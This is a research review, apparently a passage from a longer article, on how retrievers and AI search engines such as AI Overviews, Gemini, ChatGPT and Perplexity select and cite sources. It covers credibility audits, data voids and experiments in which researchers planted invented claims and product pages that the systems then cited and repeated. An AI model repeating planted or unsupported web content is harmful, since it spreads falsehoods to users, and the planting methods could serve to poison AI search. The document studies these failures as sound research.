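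The researchers had a language model compare samples of documents and describe what set the favoured ones apart. A second model used that description to sort new documents. Annotators had mostly marked complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics as relevant, and the retrievers favoured similar texts over fragments, niche technical texts and step-by-step guides. The claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, came from heavily visited Wikipedia articles, so the popularity of those pages affected which documents the retrievers learned to treat as relevant.

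Valentini and colleagues also took Wikipedia paragraphs with very high and very low priors, matched them on features such as length, and generated queries for each. The retrievers found the high-prior paragraphs more easily, and the gap was much smaller for BM25. The researchers don't claim to have shown causation in real retrievers, and they didn't measure effects on generated answers.

A relevance prior can also be useful. Among ordinary web pages, the low-prior group included badly formatted and commercial pages, while high-prior pages were clear and educational. For supplement X, the prior might favour the health agency's page over the shop's. It might also lower the rank of a correct answer that appears only in a technical paper or halfway down a long guide.

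### Short, early and literal matches

A retriever may prefer a passage for its popular subject or for its form, meaning how it is written. One way to tell these preferences apart is to replace a famous name with an obscure one in both the query and the passage. If the score falls, the retriever favours the familiar subject. If the score falls only when an editor moves the answer further down or adds more text around it, the retriever favours the original form. The relevance priors mix the two preferences, since they favour both mainstream topics and self-contained summaries.

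In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested how a document's form affects its retrieval score. They compared pairs of documents that both contained the answer but differed in one respect. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, had the answer near the start, spelled a name exactly as the query did, or repeated that name.

The researchers then combined these features in documents without the answer. In one example, the query is who published the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. The first document repeats the title twice and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The second names the publisher, Ubisoft, but in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of 250 such pairs. This is close to a worst case, since few real pages put an answer in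 text about something else, though a passage cut from a long page can cover several subjects.

To test the effect on generated answers, Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a false answer to the first kind of document. Retrievers preferred this altered document to the one with the true answer every time. When GPT-4o models received the false document, performance was 34% lower than with no document. When GPT-4o received the document with the true answer, it was right 93.6% of the time. The model read only one document in each case, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it receives a true passage along with the false one.

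Retrievers favour early answers largely because of their training data. News articles put the main point first, and in MS MARCO, a widely used training set, the relevant text is also concentrated near the start. Yu and colleagues trained eight language models as retrievers on questions whose answers were all at the beginning, all in the middle or all at the end of documents. In every case, the retriever favoured the position used in its training. Training on an even mixture of the three positions cut the sensitivity to position by 56–87%, and the average quality of the results stayed competitive.

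Retrievers may favour AI-written text for a similar reason. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) discusses earlier work that attributes this bias to a preference for wording that a language model can easily predict.

An unpopular page can benefit from any of these preferences if its writing fits them, as the headline of the health blog about supplement X did.

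### Dates and language models as rerankers

Some systems use a language model to rerank the shortlist by relevance. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a date alone could change the order. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, each sort 100 passages per query. They then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the bottom-ranked one, and had the models sort them again.

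Every model moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. The average date in the top 10 became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and query set, and one passage moved 95 places. The average effect was small, since sorting by date alone would have made the top 10 more recent by 90 years. In a second test, models chose between two equally relevant passages, then chose again after the preferred one was dated 1980 and the other 2025. The smaller Llama model changed its choice in 25% of cases and the larger Qwen model in 9%.

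These figures probably overstate the effect. The top passages had the oldest dates, so even random reshuffling would have made the top 10 look newer. In the second test, any change in a model's choice counted as a preference for the newer date. A run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much the order changes when dates don't differ. The models are also two or more years old, and the larger ones' results generally changed less.

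Favoring pages with recent dates reduces the advantage of old pages with many links, and it could help when facts have changed. But a website can change the date on a page without changing the content, so a shop that updates its date every week might rank above a medical review from 2019 that is still correct.

### Rewriting queries and changing the index

Rewriting the user's query before the search might reduce the preferences for form. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tried five methods on six retrievers, using the document pairs from Fayyaz and colleagues. Simply asking a language model to rephrase the query reduced the measured bias by 54% on average. The measure was a t-statistic:

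t = average score difference between the paired documents / standard error of that difference

A t-statistic can fall because the average difference shrinks or because the scores become noisier. Goyal and colleagues found signs of noisier scores. After rephrasing, the scores depended more on where the answer was and on how often the query's words appeared, even though t was lower for both preferences.

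Rephrasing also did little against the documents that combined several features. One retriever, CoCoDR, had chosen the document with the answer in 2.0% of pairs, and rephrasing raised this to 3.6%. A method called HyDE raised it to 20.0%. In HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches for similar passages. The best result was 26.0%, but the researchers had first trained the language model on the article that contained the answer, which a system searching for an unknown page can't do. HyDE might also make the system favor expected answers more, because the imaginary passage will usually contain the answer the language model considers likely. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this.

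Other repairs change the documents before anyone searches. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how easy different subjects are to find. The researchers used each subject's related subjects in Wikidata as queries and counted how often the subject ranked in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever averaged about 11%, compared with about 6% for random selection. A simple model could predict a subject's result from its embedding alone, so the researchers could identify likely blind spots without running any searches.

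The ARGUS system looks up each hard-to-find name in Wikipedia and adds background text to the documents that mention it. Across eight retrievers and three benchmarks, this raised the quality of the top 10 results by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Adding random passages helped much less. On part of one benchmark, random passages raised the BGE-M3 retriever's score from 10.4 to 10.9, while ARGUS raised it to 13.9.

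The simplest version of ARGUS stores two extra copies of a document for each name it flags, which on one benchmark meant almost five extra copies per document. In another version, a language model works the background into the document and the result replaces the original, so the index doesn't grow. Most of the gain remains (13.5 in the same test). But subjects without a Wikipedia article get little help, and these may be the most obscure ones.

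Nobody has shown that these repairs reduce a retriever's tendency to favor passages containing the expected answer. More background on Mukul Roy might help a retriever find passages about him, but both citizenship sentences already name him, so it would still have to choose between the one that says India and the one that says Bulgaria.

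## What AI search engines cite, compared with ordinary search

The third step of the argument against popular rankings is that skewed or low-credibility pages reach the model. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 tested this on live products, mostly with Google, by putting the same questions to an AI search engine and an ordinary one and comparing the pages each returned.

These audits record only cited pages, and models don't cite everything they read, so a low rate of bad citations is weaker evidence about retrieval than a high rate would be.

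### How auditors measure popularity

Auditors use public lists that rank websites by traffic. Tranco, a list for academic research, ranks the million most popular domains (a domain is the main part of a web address, such as nytimes.com). Cisco publishes a similar list based on how often devices look up each domain in the internet's address system. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) used the Cisco list and reports that it draws on over 100 billion requests a day from 65 million users. Apps also look up domains in the background, so a domain can rank high even if few people read it.

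Both lists measure only the popularity of a site, so a YouTube video with 12 views counts as a popular source. They can show whether AI search favours popular sites, but not whether a retriever favours familiar subjects or expected answers.

### How auditors measure credibility

Many audits take their credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates more than 9,200 media sources. Its rating for factual reporting combines four assessments: failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). It also classifies sources as high credibility (trustworthy), medium credibility (inconsistent or not open enough about themselves) or low credibility (questionable or promoting conspiracy theories and pseudoscience).

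Two newspapers in the same class can differ a lot in reliability. PC1 is a finer measure that scores each of 11,520 websites from 0 to 1. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), its creators took ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating company NewsGuard, an index of unreliable sources and two lists by fact-checkers and researchers. They then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination that best captures what the ratings have in common. Xu and colleagues report scores of 1.000 for Reuters, 0.859 for the New York Times and 0.407 for Facebook.

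Both measures leave out many sites. Aral and colleagues found a Media Bias/Fact Check rating for only about a fifth of the domains in their results. Auditors usually drop unrated sites from the calculation, which can make an answer's sources look better or worse than they are. Suppose an answer about supplement X cites the health blog, its near-copy, the shop and a national newspaper. If only the newspaper is rated, and its rating is high, the answer's sources count as 100% credible.

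A rating for a whole site also hides differences between its pages. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews cite YouTube more than any other domain for health questions in the United States. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was the most cited institution, but the ten most cited YouTube channels did not include its channel. They did include The Infographics Show, which has no medical institution behind it. *Synthetic Sources?* similarly found that 61 of 520 cited Reddit pages were very likely AI-written. The ratings also mostly reflect a site's record in news, so a high score doesn't show that the site is a good source on medicine.

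### Popular sites in AI search and ordinary search

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025, including 5,000 real searches, debate questions, shopping queries and complex questions from Reddit. For each query, they collected the first page of ordinary results, the AI Overview if there was one, and an answer from the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with Google Search switched on. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the real searches. All three systems returned sources for 7,439 queries, and the researchers looked up each source's site in Tranco.

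| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries where the first source is from a top-1,000 site | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Share of all sources from top-1,000 sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |

AI Overviews were much less likely than ordinary search to put a popular site first, but over all sources the gap was only 1.3 percentage points. The comparison over all sources is probably the better guide to what the model reads, because the first source is the one users see first, and outsiders don't know whether the model gave it more weight than the others. Gemini used fewer popular sites by either measure, though it still took more than a quarter of its sources from just 1,000 domains.

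Part of Gemini's gap comes from publishers blocking it. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, although ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 use a setting called Google-Extended to keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. The setting doesn't apply to AI Overviews, yet AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that use it. The researchers call this surprising and have no explanation for it.

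Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found a similar pattern with 4,706 queries in September 2025. In ordinary Google results, 38% of the sites were in Tranco's top 1,000 and 89% were in its top million, compared with 34% and 85% for AI Overviews. For four other AI systems, the top-million share ranged from 81% to 86%. One of them, a version of GPT-4o that decided whether to search, was a partial exception. Those of its sources that were on Tranco's list tended to be more popular than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124 compared with 2,352. But it averaged only one link for every four answers.

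Aral and colleagues disagree. Using the Cisco list, they found that AI Overviews cited the top 1,000 sites significantly more often than ordinary search did, and less popular sites significantly less often. But 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's top million, compared with 21.2% for ordinary results, which doesn't fully fit that finding. The difference may arise because one calculation averages within each query and country, while the other may pool all queries and countries. The Cisco list also ranks sites differently from Tranco, and many of the queries came from outside the United States.

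On balance, AI search seems to rely somewhat less on popular sites than ordinary search does. This complicates the simple form of the argument, in which a model just uses the popular pages at the top of ordinary results. Popularity may still influence what AI systems retrieve, since all of them draw heavily on a small number of well-known sites.

### How much the sources overlap

Grossman and colleagues compared lists of sources with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

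similarity = pages on both lists / pages on at least one list

If two systems each return nine pages and share three, their similarity is 3/15 = 0.2. The average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Random variation between runs can't account for these low values, because two runs of the same query had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

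Differences this large also exist between ordinary search engines. On a similarity measure that gives more weight to top results, Google's ordinary results were less similar to Bing's (0.14) than to the sources in AI Overviews (0.23). A low overlap therefore shows that two systems select pages differently, but not that one selects worse pages.

Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from Google's top 10 ordinary results, and 27% were missing even from the top 100. Half a year later, using different queries, Xu and colleagues found that 52% were missing from the top 10. A page outside the top 10 in ordinary search can therefore still reach the model, probably through one of the model's own queries.

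For product recommendations, the overlap is lower still. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 queries asking for rankings of products such as smartphones, airlines and credit cards. The similarity between the domains an AI system cited and those in Google's top 10 averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o and Google had no domain in common.

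AI systems also cited newer pages than Google did. Among the consumer electronics pages that Chen and colleagues could date, the median age was 62 to 90 days for Claude, GPT-4o and Perplexity, compared with 130 days for Google. For pages about cars, it was 148 to 217 days for the AI systems and 493 days for Google. Old pages with many links may therefore have less of an advantage in AI search. However, only about 40% to 60% of Google's pages could be dated, and the rest may be newer or older.

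### Political questions and a boxing match

Citing fewer popular sites is an improvement only if their replacements are more credible. Grossman and colleagues found that both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites, even after accounting for popularity. The AI systems weren't significantly more likely to use sites with security threats.

The researchers also asked what each member of the U.S. Congress and each runner-up in the last election was known for. They looked up the sources in Media Bias/Fact Check, which had rated about half of them.

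| Rating of the source | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or low credibility | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |
| Low credibility only | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

AI Overviews were only 0.8 percentage points worse than ordinary search. They cited Congress's website less often and the New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press more often. Gemini did worse, and it relied more on Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans, and on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Many of the best-known news publishers block Gemini, which may partly explain its weaker sources.

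Even a single bad source can make an answer wrong. Hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to fight, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. The AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but the only one that claimed he had won was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A count of popular sources would have missed the problem, because Facebook is one of the most popular sites in the world.

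### Are the sources in AI Overviews less credible?

Two large audits reached opposite conclusions about the credibility of AI Overviews. In one, Aral and colleagues collected results for 11,372 queries between October 2024 and November 2025, with searches set to locations in up to 243 countries. AI Overviews cited significantly fewer sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as high-credibility than ordinary search did, and significantly more that it rates as low-credibility.

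Xu and colleagues tested this finding by sending 55,393 trending queries to Google from the United States in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. The mean PC1 score was 0.732 for the sites that AI Overviews cited and 0.611 for the other links on the same pages. The cited sites had the higher average in all 19 subject categories, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

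The choice of measure is one possible explanation, but switching from broad classes to a continuous score doesn't seem to be enough to reverse the result. Xu and colleagues argue that broad classes hide differences that PC1, a continuous score, can detect. But when they repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings, AI Overviews still scored clearly higher. That check is only partly independent, because PC1 is built partly from the same ratings. A third measure, based on links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

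A bigger problem may be that Aral and colleagues merged medium and low credibility into one group and called it "low credibility". In the political queries that Grossman and colleagues studied, nearly all the sources that would fall into this group were rated medium, so the extra "low-credibility" sources in Aral's results may mostly be middling news sites rather than conspiracy sites. The ratings also covered only 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. With 2.8 million sets of results, even a very small difference between the rated sites would be statistically significant.

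The definition of ordinary search also varies between audits. Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links per page, more than the traditional ten. Of these links, 49.9% went to platforms for user-posted content, such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews. When the researchers counted only the links nearest the top, the advantage of AI Overviews shrank and then reversed.

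| Ordinary links included | Mean PC1, AI Overviews | Mean PC1, ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The scores for AI Overviews vary a little because each row covers a slightly different set of queries.)

AI Overviews' credibility advantage thus comes mostly from the comparison with low-ranked search results that few people would reach. The top three results are slightly more credible than the sites an AI Overview cites, but the results at the bottom are much less credible.

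This may also explain a less favourable result for medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared AI Overviews with only the top five ordinary results and found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of them. Ordinary search more often returned academic health systems and government health services, while AI Overviews more often cited commercial health publishers. In the supplement example, this difference would favour the health blog over the health agency, although a commercial publisher can also be accurate.

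But the choice of links can't explain the whole disagreement. Aral and colleagues used the first page of ordinary results, and in Xu's data AI Overviews were still slightly ahead of the first ten links. The rest could come from the queries. Almost 90% of Aral's queries came from three research collections of general questions, such as Google's Natural Questions. Xu's were searches about that day's news, and about half were about sports. A trending story gives the model many professional news sites to choose from, while a general question may bring up more hobby sites and forums.

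Google may also have improved its selection of sources between the two audits. Grossman and colleagues' political queries date from December 2025, between the audits, and show a small disadvantage for AI Overviews. But they cover one narrow type of question, so they are weak evidence for or against a trend. To separate the effect of the date from that of the queries, researchers would have to run the same queries at both times and score the sources the same way.

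On current evidence, AI Overviews seem to cite sites about as credible as those near the top of ordinary search. Cited sources missing from the first page of ordinary results don't seem to be worse. In Xu's data, their mean score was slightly higher than that of cited sources on the first page (0.757 compared with 0.724).

The results also suggest that popularity and credibility can go together. In ordinary search, Grossman and colleagues found the most popular sites in first place, and Xu and colleagues found the most credible sites there. The two audits used different queries, so the comparison is only suggestive. Lower on the result pages that Xu and colleagues studied, many links went to social platforms, which are even more popular but have low credibility scores. A ranking that favours popular sites could therefore raise or lower the credibility of results, depending on whether it promotes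 established publishers or platforms where anyone can post.

### Credible sources and unsupported claims

A credible source helps only if the answer reports it correctly. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims in AI Overviews. Of all claims, 7.0% stated something no cited page mentioned, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned facts on which the cited pages disagreed. About 42% of AI Overviews had no unsupported claims.

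Xu and colleagues used a language model to check the claims, and it agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. Still, the 11.0% figure probably overestimates the share of unsupported claims. The researchers didn't download social media posts, so a claim from a cited Facebook post could count as unsupported. If every claim that might have had such a source was supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between the time Google wrote an answer and the time the researchers downloaded the pages.

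Source quality had little relation to claim support across subject categories. Mean PC1 scores for source quality ranged from 0.536 for beauty and fashion to 0.769 for science. Yet excluding fast-changing queries, the share of supported claims was between 85.9% and 94.8% in 18 of the 19 categories. Health had the highest share of supported claims, although science had more credible sources.

Better sources alone would therefore fix only part of the problem. Suppose 90% of an engine's claims cite a credible site and 89% are supported by the cited page. If the two are independent, about 80% of claims meet both conditions. Replacing every weak site with a credible one would raise that share to 89%, and the remaining 11% would still misreport or go beyond their sources.

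### News sources in chat assistants

Yang studied how chat assistants cite the news, using 366,087 citations from real conversations between March and May 2025. The conversations took place on a website where users compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. The data covered 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
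|---|---|---|---|
| Share of news citations going to the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets (PC1 above 0.5) | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few established news outlets, most of them highly rated. Reuters alone received 22.8% of their news citations. These models had both the narrowest selection of outlets and the largest share of high-quality ones.

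Most of the outlets were centrist, and left-leaning ones greatly outnumbered right-leaning ones. Yang measured an outlet's leaning by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared its articles, which may not match the slant of its reporting. Yang also notes that earlier audits found a similar lean in ordinary Google results, so AI search may have inherited it. The figures show a political skew in the models' citations, but they don't measure whether that skew makes the models' answers less true.

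In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets significantly affected which answer users preferred, though a small effect could have gone undetected in a sample of this size. Users tended to choose the longer answer. Training a model on user preferences would therefore probably do little to make it cite better sources.

News makes up a small part of what these systems cite, and credibility ratings cover much less of the other material. Chen and colleagues sorted the sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics into independent media, company websites and social platforms. Google's ordinary results were 41% independent media, 26% company websites and 34% social platforms. Claude took 65% of its sources from independent media and 1% from social platforms, while Gemini took 46% each from independent media and company websites.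 When the user wanted to buy something, company websites made up 52% to 68% of the sources in every AI system. These sites may be reliable about prices and specifications, but the companies have an interest in how their products compare with others. The page from the shop that sells supplement X would count as a company website.

### A test with 100 debunked claims

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat assistants on subjects where misinformation is common, because ordinary questions may have few low-credibility pages to find. The researchers used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, U.S. politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues in various countries. They put each claim to the assistants in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check the claim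 and three as a user who already believed it.

The researchers rated the sources with Media Bias/Fact Check and added their own categories for sites such as government pages and fact-checkers. They excluded sources without a rating. The last row of the table gives the share of the answers' factual statements that the cited pages supported, whether or not those pages were credible.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
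|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements with support | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |

Only about 1 in 50 of GPT-5's rated sources was non-credible, but about 1 in 7 of its conversations cited a disinformation site, partly because it cited so many pages. Perplexity cited fewer than a third as many pages, and far fewer of its conversations cited a disinformation site. A higher cutoff on the number of pages may therefore bring in more good sources and still raise the chance of including at least one bad one.

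The war in Ukraine was among the hardest subjects, and GPT-4o's non-credible share rose to 4.6% on it. Across the four assistants, the researchers counted about 130 citations of disinformation sources on the war, roughly three quarters of them to outlets with ties to Russian propaganda, such as the Pravda network. This is direct evidence for the third step of the argument, because the pages reached the models and appeared in their citations. The researchers didn't measure how popular the sites were, so we can't conclude that popularity brought them there.

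In Qwen Chat answers that cited at least one non-credible site, such sites supported about 60% of the factual statements. But across all four assistants, non-credible sites supported no more than 1.4% of statements on average.

A slightly larger share of GPT-4o's sources were non-credible when users believed a claim than when they wanted to check it (2.7% compared with 1.8%), but the margins of error overlap. In the 58 conversations where GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, 0.4% of its sources were non-credible, compared with 2.2% in the others. The switch was automatic, so the two groups may have had different questions, and the comparison doesn't show that thinking caused the lower rate.

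The assistants may do worse on new rumours than they did in this test. Every claim came from a fact-checking article, and the researchers only reworded the claims to make that article harder to find. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of their conversations, but there may be no fact-checking article to cite when a false claim is a few hours old. However, the claims were chosen because they attract misinformation, so the assistants probably cited bad sources more often than they would for everyday questions.

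### From the citations to the text of the answer

A list of citations doesn't show how much each source contributed to the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 11,000 questions from Google's Natural Questions. It compared ordinary Google results, GPT-4o-mini with web search, and Google's AI Overviews, and used Perplexity's search as a further check.

The systems drew on different kinds of site. Encyclopedias and reference works supplied 27.3% of GPT-4o-mini's citations but only about 10% of the sources in AI Overviews and ordinary results. Social platforms and forums supplied 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary results. The 13.4% is much lower than the 49.9% in Xu's audit, another sign that findings about ordinary search depend heavily on the queries and on which links an audit counts.

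To estimate how much of each source ended up in an answer, the researchers split the answer into individual statements. They divided every cited page into passages of about 100 words and used a language model to score how well each passage supported each statement. A page's score was its best passage's score, averaged over the statements. They then compared the scores of pages cited in the same answer.

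In AI Overviews, Wikipedia scored 5.4 percentage points above average, government sites 3.5 points below and social platforms 22.1 points below. So AI Overviews seem to use much less from a Reddit thread than from the other pages they cite. That would reduce the harm from low-credibility posts, but it also means a varied list of sources can make an answer look more varied than it is.

The gap for social platforms may partly come from the method, which scores each page by its best-matching passage. Posts on these platforms are often short, and a longer page has more passages that could happen to match. Short pages scored well below average in AI Overviews, but this difference almost disappeared in a smaller sample when the researchers averaged over all passages. A low score also doesn't mean that the model ignored a useful page, since the page might have been irrelevant or repeated what other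 pages covered.

GPT-4o-mini also hedged less when it used search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of its words without search and 1.5% with it. The share in AI Overviews was 1.0%, though these come from a different model and have a shorter style. Less hedging is reasonable if the retrieved pages settle the question, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers became more accurate, so they can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

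## Subjects on which few pages exist

Audits that average over thousands of questions mostly cover subjects with plenty of good pages, but some questions have almost none. A "data void" is a search for which little reliable material exists, so whatever pages do exist rank high without competition. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Golebiewski and boyd, who described it in a 2019 report for the Data & Society Research Institute.

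Bad pages can reach the top of a void because a search engine that returns ten results returns the best ten it has, even if all of them are poor. Suppose the shop in the earlier example starts selling supplement X under a new brand name, and a user asks whether the brand shortens a cold. The shop's page might have a similarity score of 0.9. The medical review and the health agency's page never mention the brand, so they might score 0.3, like hundreds of other pages about colds. After multiplying by popularity, the shop's page would still rank first, with 0.72 to the agency's 0.21. The false site in Germano and Sobbrio's model gained from having few rivals that gave the same answer, while the shop's page has no real rivals, whatever their answer.

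Golebiewski and boyd described several ways data voids arise. Breaking news creates one until reporters have established the facts. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, searches for the town's name brought up false claims that left-wing groups were responsible. A newly coined term is a void because only the people who coined it have written about it, and an old term can become one when serious writers stop using it. Two phrases for the same subject can lead to separate sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018. A search that presupposes a conspiracy theory may return few reliable pages because no expert has written a rebuttal.

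### Why good averages can hide bad answers

Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, a reporter received one with the claim that "eating the right rocks" can be healthy. The advice apparently came from the satirical newspaper the Onion, according to Fortune (2024). In another Fortune (2024) article, a Google spokesperson replied that such examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and didn't represent most people's experience. This was probably true, and it is also a fair description of a data void, since few serious pages discuss whether eating rocks is healthy.

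A system can fail badly on uncommon queries and still have high average accuracy. If 1% of questions concern subjects with few pages, and a system answers 30% of those correctly and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 94.35%, less than one percentage point below the 95% it would have without them. But if each of the 2 billion people who see AI Overviews asked one such question a year, that would be more than 5 million questions a day.

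Nobody knows how many searches fall into data voids. Google has placed warning banners above search results that it considered low-quality, irrelevant or rapidly changing. Robertson and Williams (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and got a banner for about 1% of them. The banners for low quality stopped appearing in August 2024, although the average quality of the results hardly changed. Using models they trained to recognise voids, the researchers identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as there had been banners for low quality. The models may be wrong about some of these, and queries shared on social media aren't typical searches, but Google's banners probably missed most low-quality voids.

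Fiction can also fill the gap when a subject has few factual pages. The Next Web (2026) reported at least 20 AI Overviews that presented entries from SCP as fact. SCP is a collection of horror stories written in the style of research files. One story is about a toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person, and the AI Overview answered as if it were the toaster. The site has a clear disclaimer, but there are no factual pages about the toaster to retrieve instead. The same article cites an analysis that put the accuracy of AI Overviews at about 91%.

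### An experiment with an invented concept

In October 2026, Southern reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four English-language AI search tools had cited a concept that researchers made up, while posts on other topics mostly failed. The details match an experiment by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. The researchers, based at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested four English-language systems (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six Chinese ones.

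The researchers wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a topic that people already discussed online. Before publication, none of the ten systems could give specific information about the concept or the product. The researchers included distinctive phrases or figures in each article so they could recognise their material in an answer. They then queried all ten systems every day for a week in April 2026.

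| | Invented concept | Opinion on an existing topic | Invented product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that cited an article within a week | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Answers that cited an article | 62.9% | 18.8% | 36.4% |
| Answers that repeated a distinctive detail | 32.2% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only systems that cited an article at least once, and only their answers from the day of that first citation onward. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail. All four English-language systems cited the concept article, but only Perplexity cited the opinion article, and none cited the product article.

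The result for the opinion fits the idea that voids are the problem, because other people's pages on the topic competed with the planted ones. The result for the product is harder to explain, since nobody else had written about it either. Perhaps questions about what to buy also match pages about rival products. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, because the three topics differ in several ways.

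In a follow-up in the same paper, the researchers invented ten more topics, including foods, places and kinds of entertainment, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one system's answers within a week, and a typical topic was cited by about five systems. The press report's summary that other topics mostly failed therefore doesn't hold for this follow-up. These results suggest that a newly invented topic has a good chance of reaching at least one AI system, but a lower chance of reaching any particular one.

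The choice of website also mattered. In five comparisons of matching articles, the one on a site that AI systems often cite always appeared in answers before the one on a site they rarely cite. On one topic, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations in a week. Many of the often-cited sites let anyone post. Liu and colleagues tried 22 of them, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to a new user opening an account and posting. An unknown author's page can therefore benefit from being on a site that AI systems often cite.

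The researchers deleted their false articles after 11 days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao kept citing the ones about the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test. Marketing companies already sell this kind of publicity. One charged $14 to post articles about a research method the researchers had invented, and within an hour Doubao cited one of the articles and repeated its made-up details.

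### 56 invented claims

Guerra and colleagues ran a larger test at New York University Abu Dhabi. They invented 56 claims, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. One question was why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. Six of the nine answers cited the page with the made-up explanation, and two more listed it among their sources.

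Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 included a warning or some hedging. The other 109, or 22% of all 504 answers, repeated the material without any. These rates apply to people who have already heard a false claim and search for it in the same words. Someone who asks a general question about aircraft would be much less likely to encounter the page.

The researchers used three kinds of website, which differed in how easily search engines could find them.

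| Where the page appeared | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website that Google knew about | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% |

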